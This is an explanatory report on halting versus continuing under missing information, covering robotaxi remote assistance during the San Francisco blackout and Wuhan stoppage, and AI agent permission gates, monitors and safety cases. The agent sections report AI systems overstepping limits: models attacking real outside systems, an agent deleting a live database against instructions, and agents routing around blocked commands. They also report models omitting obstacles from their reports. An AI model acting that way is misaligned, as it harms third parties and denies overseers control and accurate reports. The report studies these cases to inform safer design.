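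Waymo's assistants respond only to such requests and do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven American companies, found that all seven refused to disclose this. Some did say that if the link fails or becomes too slow, the car seeks a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road.

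All seven also told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case where that protection failed. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

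The assistant was available and the car was stopped, but the assistant still gave the wrong answer. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence contributed. The assistant was in Michigan, so the licence is an unlikely explanation, but the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

When a car asks an assistant whether a bus has active signals, it is unsure itself, so it has little evidence for overruling a wrong answer. The car could require a second assistant to confirm any "no" before it passes the bus, since a mistaken "no" may put a child at risk, while a mistaken "yes" causes only a short wait.

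### When everyone asks at once

An assistance centre staffed for an ordinary day can have far too few people in an emergency. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles has 12 assistants who can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 24 a minute.

On an ordinary day, each vehicle sends one request every 50 minutes of driving. That makes 20 requests a minute across the fleet, which the staff can handle. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about seven seconds for a staff member to become free. The answer then takes another half a minute.

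Then a blackout turns off the traffic lights, and each vehicle asks once per 10 minutes of driving. With the whole fleet moving, that would be 100 requests a minute. Vehicles stop faster than the staff can release them, until so few are moving that they send only 24 requests a minute. Let *N* be the number of vehicles, *k* the number of requests the staff can answer per minute, and *D* the minutes of driving between requests. When demand exceeds capacity, the number of moving vehicles settles at

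*M* = *kD*

and each stopped vehicle waits

*W* = (*N* − *M*)/*k*

minutes. Here *M* is 24 × 10 = 240, so 760 vehicles are standing still, and *W* is 760/24, or about 32 minutes. A typical vehicle drives for 10 minutes and then blocks the road for half an hour.

The queue also builds quickly. At first, it grows by about 76 vehicles a minute, even as staff release others. About 300 vehicles are stationary after five minutes and about 480 after ten. If a manager takes 15 minutes to recognise the problem, most of the fleet will already be stuck.

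The example exaggerates the speed because it assumes the blackout affects every vehicle at the same moment. It also leaves out that stationary vehicles get in the way of others, which then need help more often. If that doubles the rate to one request per 5 minutes, only 120 vehicles keep moving.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

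Officials described the consequences at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That figure may count some cars more than once, since Fortune put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

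The line that emergency workers use to reach Waymo was overloaded too. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* (2026), and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car in the way of a fire truck. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that his texts continued for three hours. San Francisco told the state regulator that the city's records cannot provide a complete picture, so there may have been other effects.

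Waymo paused its service that evening, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed the next afternoon. It has since begun sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". It told the hearing that it had improved hotline training and created a system to rank problems by urgency. It apologised for the disruption but would not say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or how many assistants it has relative to its fleet, though it had published the worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

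Giving the cars information about power cuts is a sensible change, because many of them were requesting much the same confirmation. A single message that the lights are out across a district can answer part of each request. It doesn't show whether a particular junction is clear, or whether a police officer is directing traffic there, as officers were that night. With fewer confirmations, the cars move closer to continuing by default. This should reduce spurious halts, but a person will be less likely to catch any mistakes at dark junctions before the cars act on them.

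Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, say in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that large fleets should face extra permit conditions to show that they can cope with such failures.

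In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that a system that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4. He also suspects that companies handle queues of cars waiting for help badly. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so releasing the car at the front might have freed several behind it, while releasing one from the middle would have achieved nothing. Software that treats every car as a separate case cannot prioritize the one at the front. The backlog Waymo mentioned is consistent with his suspicion, but a well-run queue with too few people handling it could also produce one.

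Remote help can fail for reasons other than a shortage of staff. In the Austin ambulance incident, no blackout had overloaded the assistants, yet a police officer got in and drove the Waymo away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In an official statement, police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said that passengers had got out safely, with no injuries. The commonly cited figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a news video, according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*.

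Press accounts give more detail. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on a Chinese news site, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. It gives no source for this cause. It also reports 80 to 100 cars stopped on main roads, several rear-end crashes, and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The Korean journalist 김 (2026) also mentions rear-end crashes in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, but relies on Chinese media, so this is not independent confirmation. Crashes without injuries would be consistent with the police statement.

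One passenger told reporters that the car's emergency button cut off every call and that it took more than 20 attempts to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), got through in seconds to an agent who blamed a network fault. This somewhat supports the lost-connection account, though the agent may have known little about the cause. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought a cloud communication problem or a software flaw was possible.

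By early September, more than five months after the stoppage, Baidu had not published a cause or said what it had changed. A city official had promised in April to make the findings public. China suspended new permits for driverless cars after the stoppage (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026) and had resumed issuing them by late July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026). In August, Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan and listed network faults and interrupted communications among the risks that passengers accept when they book.

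If the press account is right, more assistants would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars could not reach them. In San Francisco, the connection worked at least well enough for requests to pile up. China has since drafted a rule requiring cars to handle a lost connection on their own.

### Why a safe halt can be unsafe for a fleet

An engineer who estimates *S*, the expected harm of halting, for one car usually assumes normal conditions, in which other traffic can pass, a recovery crew is free, and an ambulance can take another street. Each of these assumptions becomes less likely to hold as more cars halt.

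Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, and an ambulance can choose between two routes that cross 20 junctions each and share none. One stopped car can block at most one route, so the ambulance takes the other. If 100 cars stop at different junctions chosen at random, both routes are blocked more than three-quarters of the time. Each decision to stop may still be reasonable by that car's own calculation, which doesn't account for the other 99 cars.

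The number of recovery crews also limits how quickly stopped cars can be cleared. If a company had ten crews that could each clear two cars an hour, retrieving the 63 cars in San Francisco would take more than three hours. Drivers who see one stranded robotaxi a month can easily pass it, but during the blackout they met groups of them. One resident told Fortune that five were crowding the junction outside his apartment.

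Cars can also fail from a common cause, as redundant sensors do. If each of 1,000 cars independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stranded at any moment, one would be stranded on average, and the chance of 100 at once would be practically zero. But a blackout, a faulty software update or the loss of a shared server can strand many of them at once. Records of ordinary days are therefore a poor guide to how many cars a company might have to rescue at the same time.

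### Comparing the remedies

The queue example roughly shows what different measures achieve. The table assumes the blackout lasts long enough for the numbers to stabilize.

| Measure during the blackout | Vehicles moving | Vehicles stopped in the road | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 760 | 32 min |
| Half as many requests per vehicle | 480 | 520 | 22 min |
| Twice as many assistants (24) | 480 | 520 | 11 min |
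| Five times as many assistants (60) | About 950 | About 50 | 30 s |
| Taking 800 vehicles out of service | About 190 | About 10 | About 35 s |

Halving the requests or doubling the staff would still leave more than half the fleet stopped in the road. For the original 12 assistants to clear the queue, each vehicle could request help no more than once every 42 minutes.

In the last row, withdrawing four-fifths of the fleet reduces the number of moving vehicles by only about 50, because most of the other withdrawn vehicles would have been standing still anyway. It also frees hundreds of stretches of road. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service earlier, although the real numbers of cars and requests are unknown.

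The withdrawn vehicles still have to return to a depot, however, and may request help on the way. If each of the 800 needs 20 minutes of driving to get there, they will make about 1,600 requests, which 12 assistants will need at least 67 minutes to answer. Sending the vehicles in waves does not shorten that time, but it lets them wait parked at the kerb instead of in junctions, provided that each can find a legal space nearby. Waymo withdrew its cars this way, but only after many had stalled.

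When the trouble is local, a company that serves several cities can reassign assistants from a quiet city to a blacked-out one within minutes, which is much cheaper than keeping 48 extra people idle in each. Cummings wants the federal government to ensure that backup remote operations exist for catastrophic failures. But sharing staff does not help when a software fault affects every city at once, and no number of assistants can help cars that have lost their connection.

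For that, the car needs a local fallback, a way to reach a good stopping place without anyone's help. Brettin and colleagues argue that a company can almost never guarantee a sufficiently reliable radio link. In their example, a car calls an operator to guide it through roadworks that its own software cannot handle. If the link degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the driving software may be unable to stop it safely because it is already outside its operational design domain. They would therefore allow remote operation only where a separate onboard system can carry out a suitable stop alone. The drawback is that this would rule out some roads where a car could drive perfectly well with help.

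Even with local fallback, a hundred cars that lose their link at the same time may all head for the same few lay-bys. Network engineers handle a similar rush of devices reconnecting after an outage by making each one wait a random time. Cars that can still drive safely could likewise finish their trips or continue for different lengths of time before parking.

To suspend service early, a company needs an automatic trigger. In the queue example, the expected wait passes two minutes within the first minute of the blackout, so a rule that stopped new trips once the wait passed two minutes would act before the streets filled up. A short burst of requests after a football match might also trigger the rule. The company could limit the disruption by suspending only the affected district and letting passengers finish their trips. Even a justified suspension can leave people stranded, because a blackout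 also stops other transport. The San Francisco resident with five robotaxis outside his door was trying to get to the airport by car because his train station had closed.

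## AI agents that lack the information or permission to act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts through software tools. People use agents to query databases, edit files, send emails and make payments, sometimes for hours without watching. An agent can usually stop by withholding its next command, and this rarely endangers anybody. Halting is therefore easier to defend as a default for agents than for cars, since a car that loses its connection and stops on a motorway is still an obstacle. But the default has no effect if the agent does not recognise that it lacks information, and stopping can cause damage if the task is half finished.

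Most AI agents get their information from text rather than from cameras or radar. That text comes from the files they open, the results their tools return, and the user's instruction, such as a request to delete a company's old customer records.

| Gap | Example | What might close it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | "Old" could mean former customers or records from before a certain date | A question to the user |
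| Missing file | The list of customers to keep is not where the user said it was | A search, then a question |
| Stale data | A colleague has changed the list since the agent read it an hour ago | Reading it again just before deleting |
| Unknown target | Two databases have the same name | Checking the address and the owner |
| Doubtful environment | The database could be a test copy or the live one | A label that the agent cannot change, or a question |

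Empty results are especially easy to misread. They may mean that no records match, that the search failed, or that the agent doesn't have permission to see the matching records. Some tools return the same empty list in all three cases. Robinson's first railway signal had a similar flaw, because it showed the driver the same thing when the battery was dead as when the track was empty.

### The agent's decision and the gate's decision

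The agent decides whether to act, ask or stop. If it tries to act, a permission gate outside the agent allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

The gate has the proposed command and a set of rules, but usually little information about what the user wanted. If the agent has permission to edit two folders and picks the wrong one, the gate will allow the edit. Only a question from the agent could have prevented the mistake. But an agent that has misread the situation will often misjudge whether to ask, and a web page it reads may contain instructions that an attacker planted. A fixed rule in the gate still applies because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

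An agent may respond to a block by looking for another way to do the same thing. If a permission gate blocks a delete command, the agent might write a short script that deletes the same files. The refusal therefore has to make clear that deleting those files is off limits by any method, and the gate has to check scripts as well as commands.

### One request at the gate

Suppose the agent proposes to delete 4,000 rows from the customer database. The gate holds the command and checks it against the rules that block actions, such as a ban on deleting payment records. None matches, but another rule requires a person to approve any deletion of more than 100 rows, so the gate sends the office manager the command, the database's address and the number of rows. The gate runs exactly that command if she approves and returns a refusal to the agent if she declines.

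Any of these steps can end without an answer, and the designers have to choose a default for each.

| Event | Fail-open gate | Fail-closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches the command | Runs it | Blocks it or refers it to a person |
| The gate cannot interpret the command | Runs it | Blocks it or refers it to a person |
| The program that checks the rules crashes | Runs it | Blocks it |
| The manager does not answer within ten minutes | Runs it | Blocks it and reports a timeout |
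| She approves after an hour | Has already run it | Checks the request again before running it |

Blocking a command that no rule matches follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default. If a manager approves a deletion late, the command needs a fresh check because it may now delete 6,000 rows instead of 4,000. Reporting a timeout differently from a refusal also helps, because the agent should drop the deletion after a refusal, but after a timeout it can do other work and resubmit the request when the manager is back.

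A gate that runs a command if the manager hasn't answered within ten minutes treats silence as approval. Suppose 1% of the requests sent to her are harmful, and she declines nine in ten of those and approves everything else. About 0.1% of the requests she approves are harmful. Among requests that arrive while she is at lunch, the share is still 1%, because her absence is unrelated to what the commands do. A request the gate runs in her absence is therefore about ten times as likely to be harmful as one she approves, and an attacker who could keep her from answering would get every request through.

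### Checks that failed open

Attackers have exploited fail-open defaults. In March 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI described how Russian state-sponsored attackers had broken into the network of a non-governmental organisation. The organisation used Duo, which asks users to confirm each login on a second device. The attackers edited a file so that the organisation's computers looked for Duo's server at the wrong address. Duo's Windows software let users in by default when it could not reach the server, so a password alone was enough to log in.

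Duo failed open by default because a fail-closed login can lock out the administrators who need to repair a broken network. CISA and the FBI still advised organisations to review that setting.

A system can fail open if it treats an error in a check as a pass. In January 2009 the developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, corrected a flaw in how it verified digital signatures. The verification function returned 1 for a valid signature, 0 for an invalid one and −1 if it could not complete the check. Several parts of the program treated every value except 0 as valid, so an attacker could pass the check with a signature too malformed to process.

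Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, changed its default for a similar problem. Administrators can have outside programs check requests to Kubernetes. An early version of this feature ignored any check that crashed or timed out, but the stable version, released in 2019, blocks the request unless the administrator chooses otherwise. This can create a deadlock if the checking program itself runs on Kubernetes. When that program crashes, Kubernetes may block the request to restart it, so administrators have to exempt the program from its own checks.

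Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, combines both defaults. Its deny rules override its allow rules, and it asks the user before running most commands that could change something. Users can also add their own checking programs, called hooks. According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, a hook blocks an action by ending with exit code 2. If it ends with code 1, the usual code for failure, Claude Code reports an error and continues. A Python hook ends with code 1 when it crashes, so it fails open. Anthropic warns about this in the documentation, and the ordinary permission rules still apply, but a company that relied on the hook alone would lose its protection.

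### Letting reads continue

A fail-closed gate doesn't have to block every action when a check is unavailable. In a hypothetical task of 200 actions, 170 might only read information, 25 might make changes that are easy to undo, and 5 might be irreversible, such as sending an email.

| Rule while nobody can approve | Actions that may continue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0 | The agent cannot even investigate the problem |
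| Block all changes | 170 | Drafts and edits have to wait |
| Block only irreversible actions | 195 | Somebody may have to undo up to 25 changes |

The figures are upper limits, because later actions may depend on a blocked one. Even so, blocking only irreversible actions lets the agent do most of its work. This rule follows from the threshold *p* > *S*/*C*, because the harm *C* is small for a wrong edit that one click can undo and larger for a wrong email, which nobody can recall.

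Read operations can cause harm. An agent can leak a password by putting it in the web address of a page it requests. A large query can slow a live database for everyone, and opening a link may cancel a subscription. A gate that sorts actions by tool name will misclassify some of these. Sorting them by effect can work better, for instance by allowing reads from local files while blocking requests to unfamiliar websites.

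Reversibility also depends on time and scale. Restoring one file from yesterday's backup is easy, but restoring a shop's database would erase today's orders.

### What people do with the prompts

Referring an action to a person works only if the person examines it. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful person would also approve most prompts if nearly all the actions were harmless.

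*Android Permissions* (2012), an older study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, measured attention more directly. In a small laboratory study, only 17% of participants looked at the permissions each phone app requested when they installed it. In a larger online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Users of a programming agent probably understand its prompts better, but they also get far more of them. If one prompt in 500 is harmful and a programmer gets 50 a day, a harmful one appears about once every ten working days, after hundreds of routine approvals.

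Many people eventually stop approving actions one at a time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That can be sensible for edits, but stepping in after the agent has sent an email is too late.

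Process operators likewise bypass shutdown functions that trip too often. A strict gate can therefore protect less than a looser one if users switch it off more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict gate catches 95% of harmful actions but users switch it off in 40% of sessions. It catches 57% overall. A gate that catches 83% but stays on in 95% of sessions catches 79%.

Anthropic's auto mode takes the second approach. A separate model checks each risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user gets far fewer prompts. In tests it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would mean about two needless blocks for an agent that takes 500 actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total,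 the agent stops and a person takes over, which limits how long the agent can try to get around a refusal.

Another option is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where its mistakes can do little damage. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The prompts that remain are more likely to deserve attention.

Needless questions from the agent itself also use up people's patience. OpenAI measures how often its models request unnecessary confirmations and groups this with deceptive behaviours, perhaps because such a request implies unjustified doubt.

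### Agents that ask or quit

Before language-model agents were common, robotics researchers studied when a robot should ask for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues gave a robot instructions such as putting a bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one were on the counter. A language model listed possible next steps, and conformal prediction narrowed the list. If more than one step remained, the robot asked a person to choose. The robot met its target success rate with 10 to 24% less human help than the alternatives tested. The guarantee of that success rate assumed the usual conditions of conformal prediction and that the person always answered correctly.

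An agent that works alone overnight has nobody to ask, so it may have to quit a task when it is unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri et al., 2025) tested quitting with 12 language models on 144 risky tasks. Another model simulated the tools, so no real harm was possible, and a model also graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. When explicitly told to quit if unsure, the agents scored on average 0.39 points higher for safety and only 0.03 lower for helpfulness. The proprietary models gained 0.64 points in safety.

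That is a good trade-off, but the tasks were chosen for their danger, so quitting was often right. In ordinary office work, where most tasks are harmless, the same instruction would make a larger share of the halts unnecessary, and the helpfulness score would probably fall further.

Agents can complete more work if they ask for missing information. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested agents on real programming problems with important details removed. Some agents had to guess, while others could question a simulated user who had the full description. Interaction improved performance by up to 74%, so an agent that solved 20 of 100 problems by guessing might solve about 35. But the models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, and they seldom asked questions by default.

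*Ask or Assume?* (2026) tried to fix this by having one agent look for missing information and another write the code. On a similar set of incomplete problems, the pair solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. Neither programming study measured safety, but both weaken the idea that every pause makes an agent less useful, because an agent that guesses wrong may spend an hour on work that somebody has to throw away. By Chow's rule, if a wrong guess wastes an hour and a question takes three minutes of the user's time, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

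Some tasks have no permitted solution, and the right response is to stop. OpenAI built a test for this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its limits. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. A model that gave up on every hard task would also score 0%, so the result is useful only alongside a measure of completed work.

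### Doubt about whether the surroundings are real

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. Their instructions did not list which systems they could attack, and said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

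The models therefore had missing or wrong information about whether their surroundings were real and which targets they had permission to attack. They responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer permissions would probably have helped.

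Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

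As in the Tempe crash, a halting threshold alone could not have fixed this, because the estimate it relied on was wrong. A gate that has a fresh model judge the evidence before any action that might affect outsiders may be more useful. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system. The fresh model should not see the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors did, and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the reasoning's conclusion that everything was simulated. The checks in auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth.

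An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. A default of halting is of little use if the agent has no way to halt, so developers need to provide an exit that ends the task and records the reason.

Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted this way only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right this time, it is hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

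An agent can also get past an obstacle without harming anyone but fail to report the obstacle. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes two tests in which the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, objects that similar scores could mean alignment has worsened, since the tests may become more misleading as models improve.

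Continuing on incomplete information is much easier to defend when the agent reports what was missing. Suppose an agent cannot find last month's sales file, uses the file from the month before, and delivers a finished forecast without mentioning the substitution. The user has no reason to check the forecast, but would have learned about the missing file if the agent had either halted or continued and reported the substitution.

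### Stopping halfway

Some tasks are unsafe to stop partway through. Suppose an agent is splitting each customer's name in a shop's database from one column into two. It converts 400,000 of a million records, deleting each old name as it goes, and then halts because a permission has expired. The shop's old software cannot find the converted names, and its new software cannot find the rest. A gate that checks each command separately can cause this kind of failure by allowing the first steps and blocking a later one.

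Databases have a standard remedy, the *transaction*, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent halts partway through, the database discards the changes made so far. This works only for changes that the database can undo. PostgreSQL, for example, can include most changes to a table's structure in a transaction, whereas MySQL makes such changes permanent immediately.

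An open transaction can also lock the records it has touched, making other programs wait. An agent that pauses mid-transaction to ask a manager a question may freeze the shop's checkout until she replies, like a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane to wait for remote assistance. The agent should ask before it opens the transaction.

For long jobs, engineers prefer checkpoints. The agent first adds the two new columns and leaves the old one in place. It then copies the names in batches of, say, 10,000 and records each completed batch, so that after a halt it can resume from the next one. The shop's software keeps using the old column until the copy is complete, and in the meantime new customers and corrections have to go into both versions. The agent deletes the old column last, perhaps weeks later. This method makes every point between batches a safe state, but it takes longer and needs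 extra storage.

A dry run, in which the agent calculates what a command would do without carrying it out, can reveal a mistake. If the user expected to delete about 40 records and the dry run lists 4,000, the agent should ask before deleting anything. The list can become out of date within minutes on a busy system, so the final command should check that the number of records has not changed.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent from Replit. He had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that it had acted after database queries came back empty, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. It also wrote that restoring the database from a saved copy was impossible, but Lemkin tried and recovered the data. Replit responded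 by automatically separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistakes during development would not affect customers' data.

An agent should test its rollback before acting, since a backup that nobody has restored may not work. Planners for driverless cars follow the same rule when they adopt a path only if it ends in a verified stop. The backup must also be stored where the agent cannot delete it.

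Rolling back a database cannot undo a payment or an email that has already been sent, though a refund or a correction may repair some of the harm. If the order of the steps is flexible, the agent should leave the irreversible ones until the end. An agent that books a trip can reserve the refundable hotel, confirm the dates with the traveller and only then buy the non-refundable flight. If it halts before buying the flight, the traveller only has to cancel the hotel.

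## Arguing for a default in a safety case

A company that has chosen a default usually has to persuade others, such as regulators or insurers, that the choice is acceptable. In many industries it does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Some regulators of driverless vehicles now require them too.

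### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot detects a dead lidar within 0.3 seconds". The evidence might be 500 tests in which engineers unplugged the lidar and the robot detected the loss within that time. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the reason is that a lidar that fails in service stops sending data, just as an unplugged one does.

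The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is often the weakest part of a safety case. For example, unplugging a robot's lidars does not show whether the robot would detect a lidar that fails by repeating its last scan. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. If the claim is that the robot detects lidar failures in less than two seconds, a log of a detection that took two seconds would be a more direct defeater, because it would show that the claim is false.

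The 500 tests also put only a weak limit on the failure rate. After *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.6% here.

Another weakness is that the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Listing possible defeaters beside each claim at least makes the writers look for ways they could be wrong.

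### Five claims for halting

A case for a halting default needs to support five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the gap in time | Tests with deliberately broken, blocked and misleading sensors | An input that is wrong but plausible |
| It can stop from every state it may enter | Braking tests, and proof that every planned path ends in a stop | A fault that disables the sensor and the brakes together |
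| The stopped state is acceptably safe for its likely duration | Collision rates for each kind of place, and recovery times | Recovery takes longer than assumed |
| Halts are neither too frequent nor simultaneous | Halts per thousand kilometres, and drills that cut off many vehicles at once | A shared server, map or software update |
| Restarting is safe | Tests with people close to and underneath the vehicle | The cause of the halt is still present |

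Designers can make it easier to show that a stop is always possible by forbidding some states. Under the limit that Brettin and colleagues propose for remote operation, for example, the safety case has to show that the onboard stop works when the radio link fails, but not that the link is reliable. Published tests support only part of this argument. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop in lane.

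Average recovery times can hide long waits in the stopped state. Suppose staff take 20 minutes on average to reach a stranded car, but one recovery in 20 takes more than two hours. Those recoveries account for at least 30% of the total time cars spend stranded. A rule can limit the wait. Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose author warns that it is not authoritative.

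Records of ordinary days provide little evidence about simultaneous halts, so a drill is better. The company could disconnect 50 vehicles on a closed site and measure how many reach a good stopping place and how long staff take to release the rest.

### The matching claims for continuing

A system that continues in a degraded form, for example at lower speed, needs a parallel set of claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
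|---|---|---|
| The system identifies what it has lost and what still works | Tests of single and combined failures | Dirt or damage that also affects the backup sensor |
| It can enter the reduced mode from every permitted state, and can still stop from there | Braking tests using only the remaining equipment | A stopping distance longer than the remaining sensors' range |
| The risk is acceptable until degraded operation ends | Detection rates with the remaining sensors, and an enforced time limit | A second failure, or a trip that outlasts the limit |
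| Degraded operation is neither too frequent nor simultaneous | Records of the time each vehicle spends in the mode | Postponed repairs, or one fault across the fleet |
| Returning to full operation is safe | Repair records and self-tests | A sensor that works only intermittently |

Continued operation in a degraded state is usually harder to argue for than halting, because the system has to keep sensing and acting while impaired. The argument also includes a smaller version of the halting case, since a degraded vehicle still needs somewhere to stop if something else fails.

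The risk can also grow without any new fault. Suppose degraded driving is three times as dangerous per hour as normal driving. A fleet that spends 1% of its time in degraded mode has a total risk 2% higher than if it always drove normally. If managers put off repairs because the vehicles still run, and that share reaches 20%, the total risk is 40% higher. A limit on degraded driving time that the vehicle enforces is therefore stronger evidence than a maintenance policy.

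### A delivery robot loses its forward lidar

A delivery robot travels at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its forward lidar fails, leaving it with only ultrasonic sensors, which detect most obstacles within a metre but can miss a dog's lead or a white cane. Staff can reach the robot in 20 minutes.

On the pavement, the lidar has just confirmed 3 metres of clear ground, which the robot would cover in two seconds. The robot detects the failure in 0.3 seconds and brakes to rest in one more second, so it stops within about 1.2 metres. The alternative, driving the remaining 600 metres to its depot at 0.5 m/s, also takes 20 minutes.

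If the robot's lidar fails with 5 metres of a road crossing left, the robot can stop where it is, or continue at 0.5 m/s for ten seconds and then wait on the far pavement.

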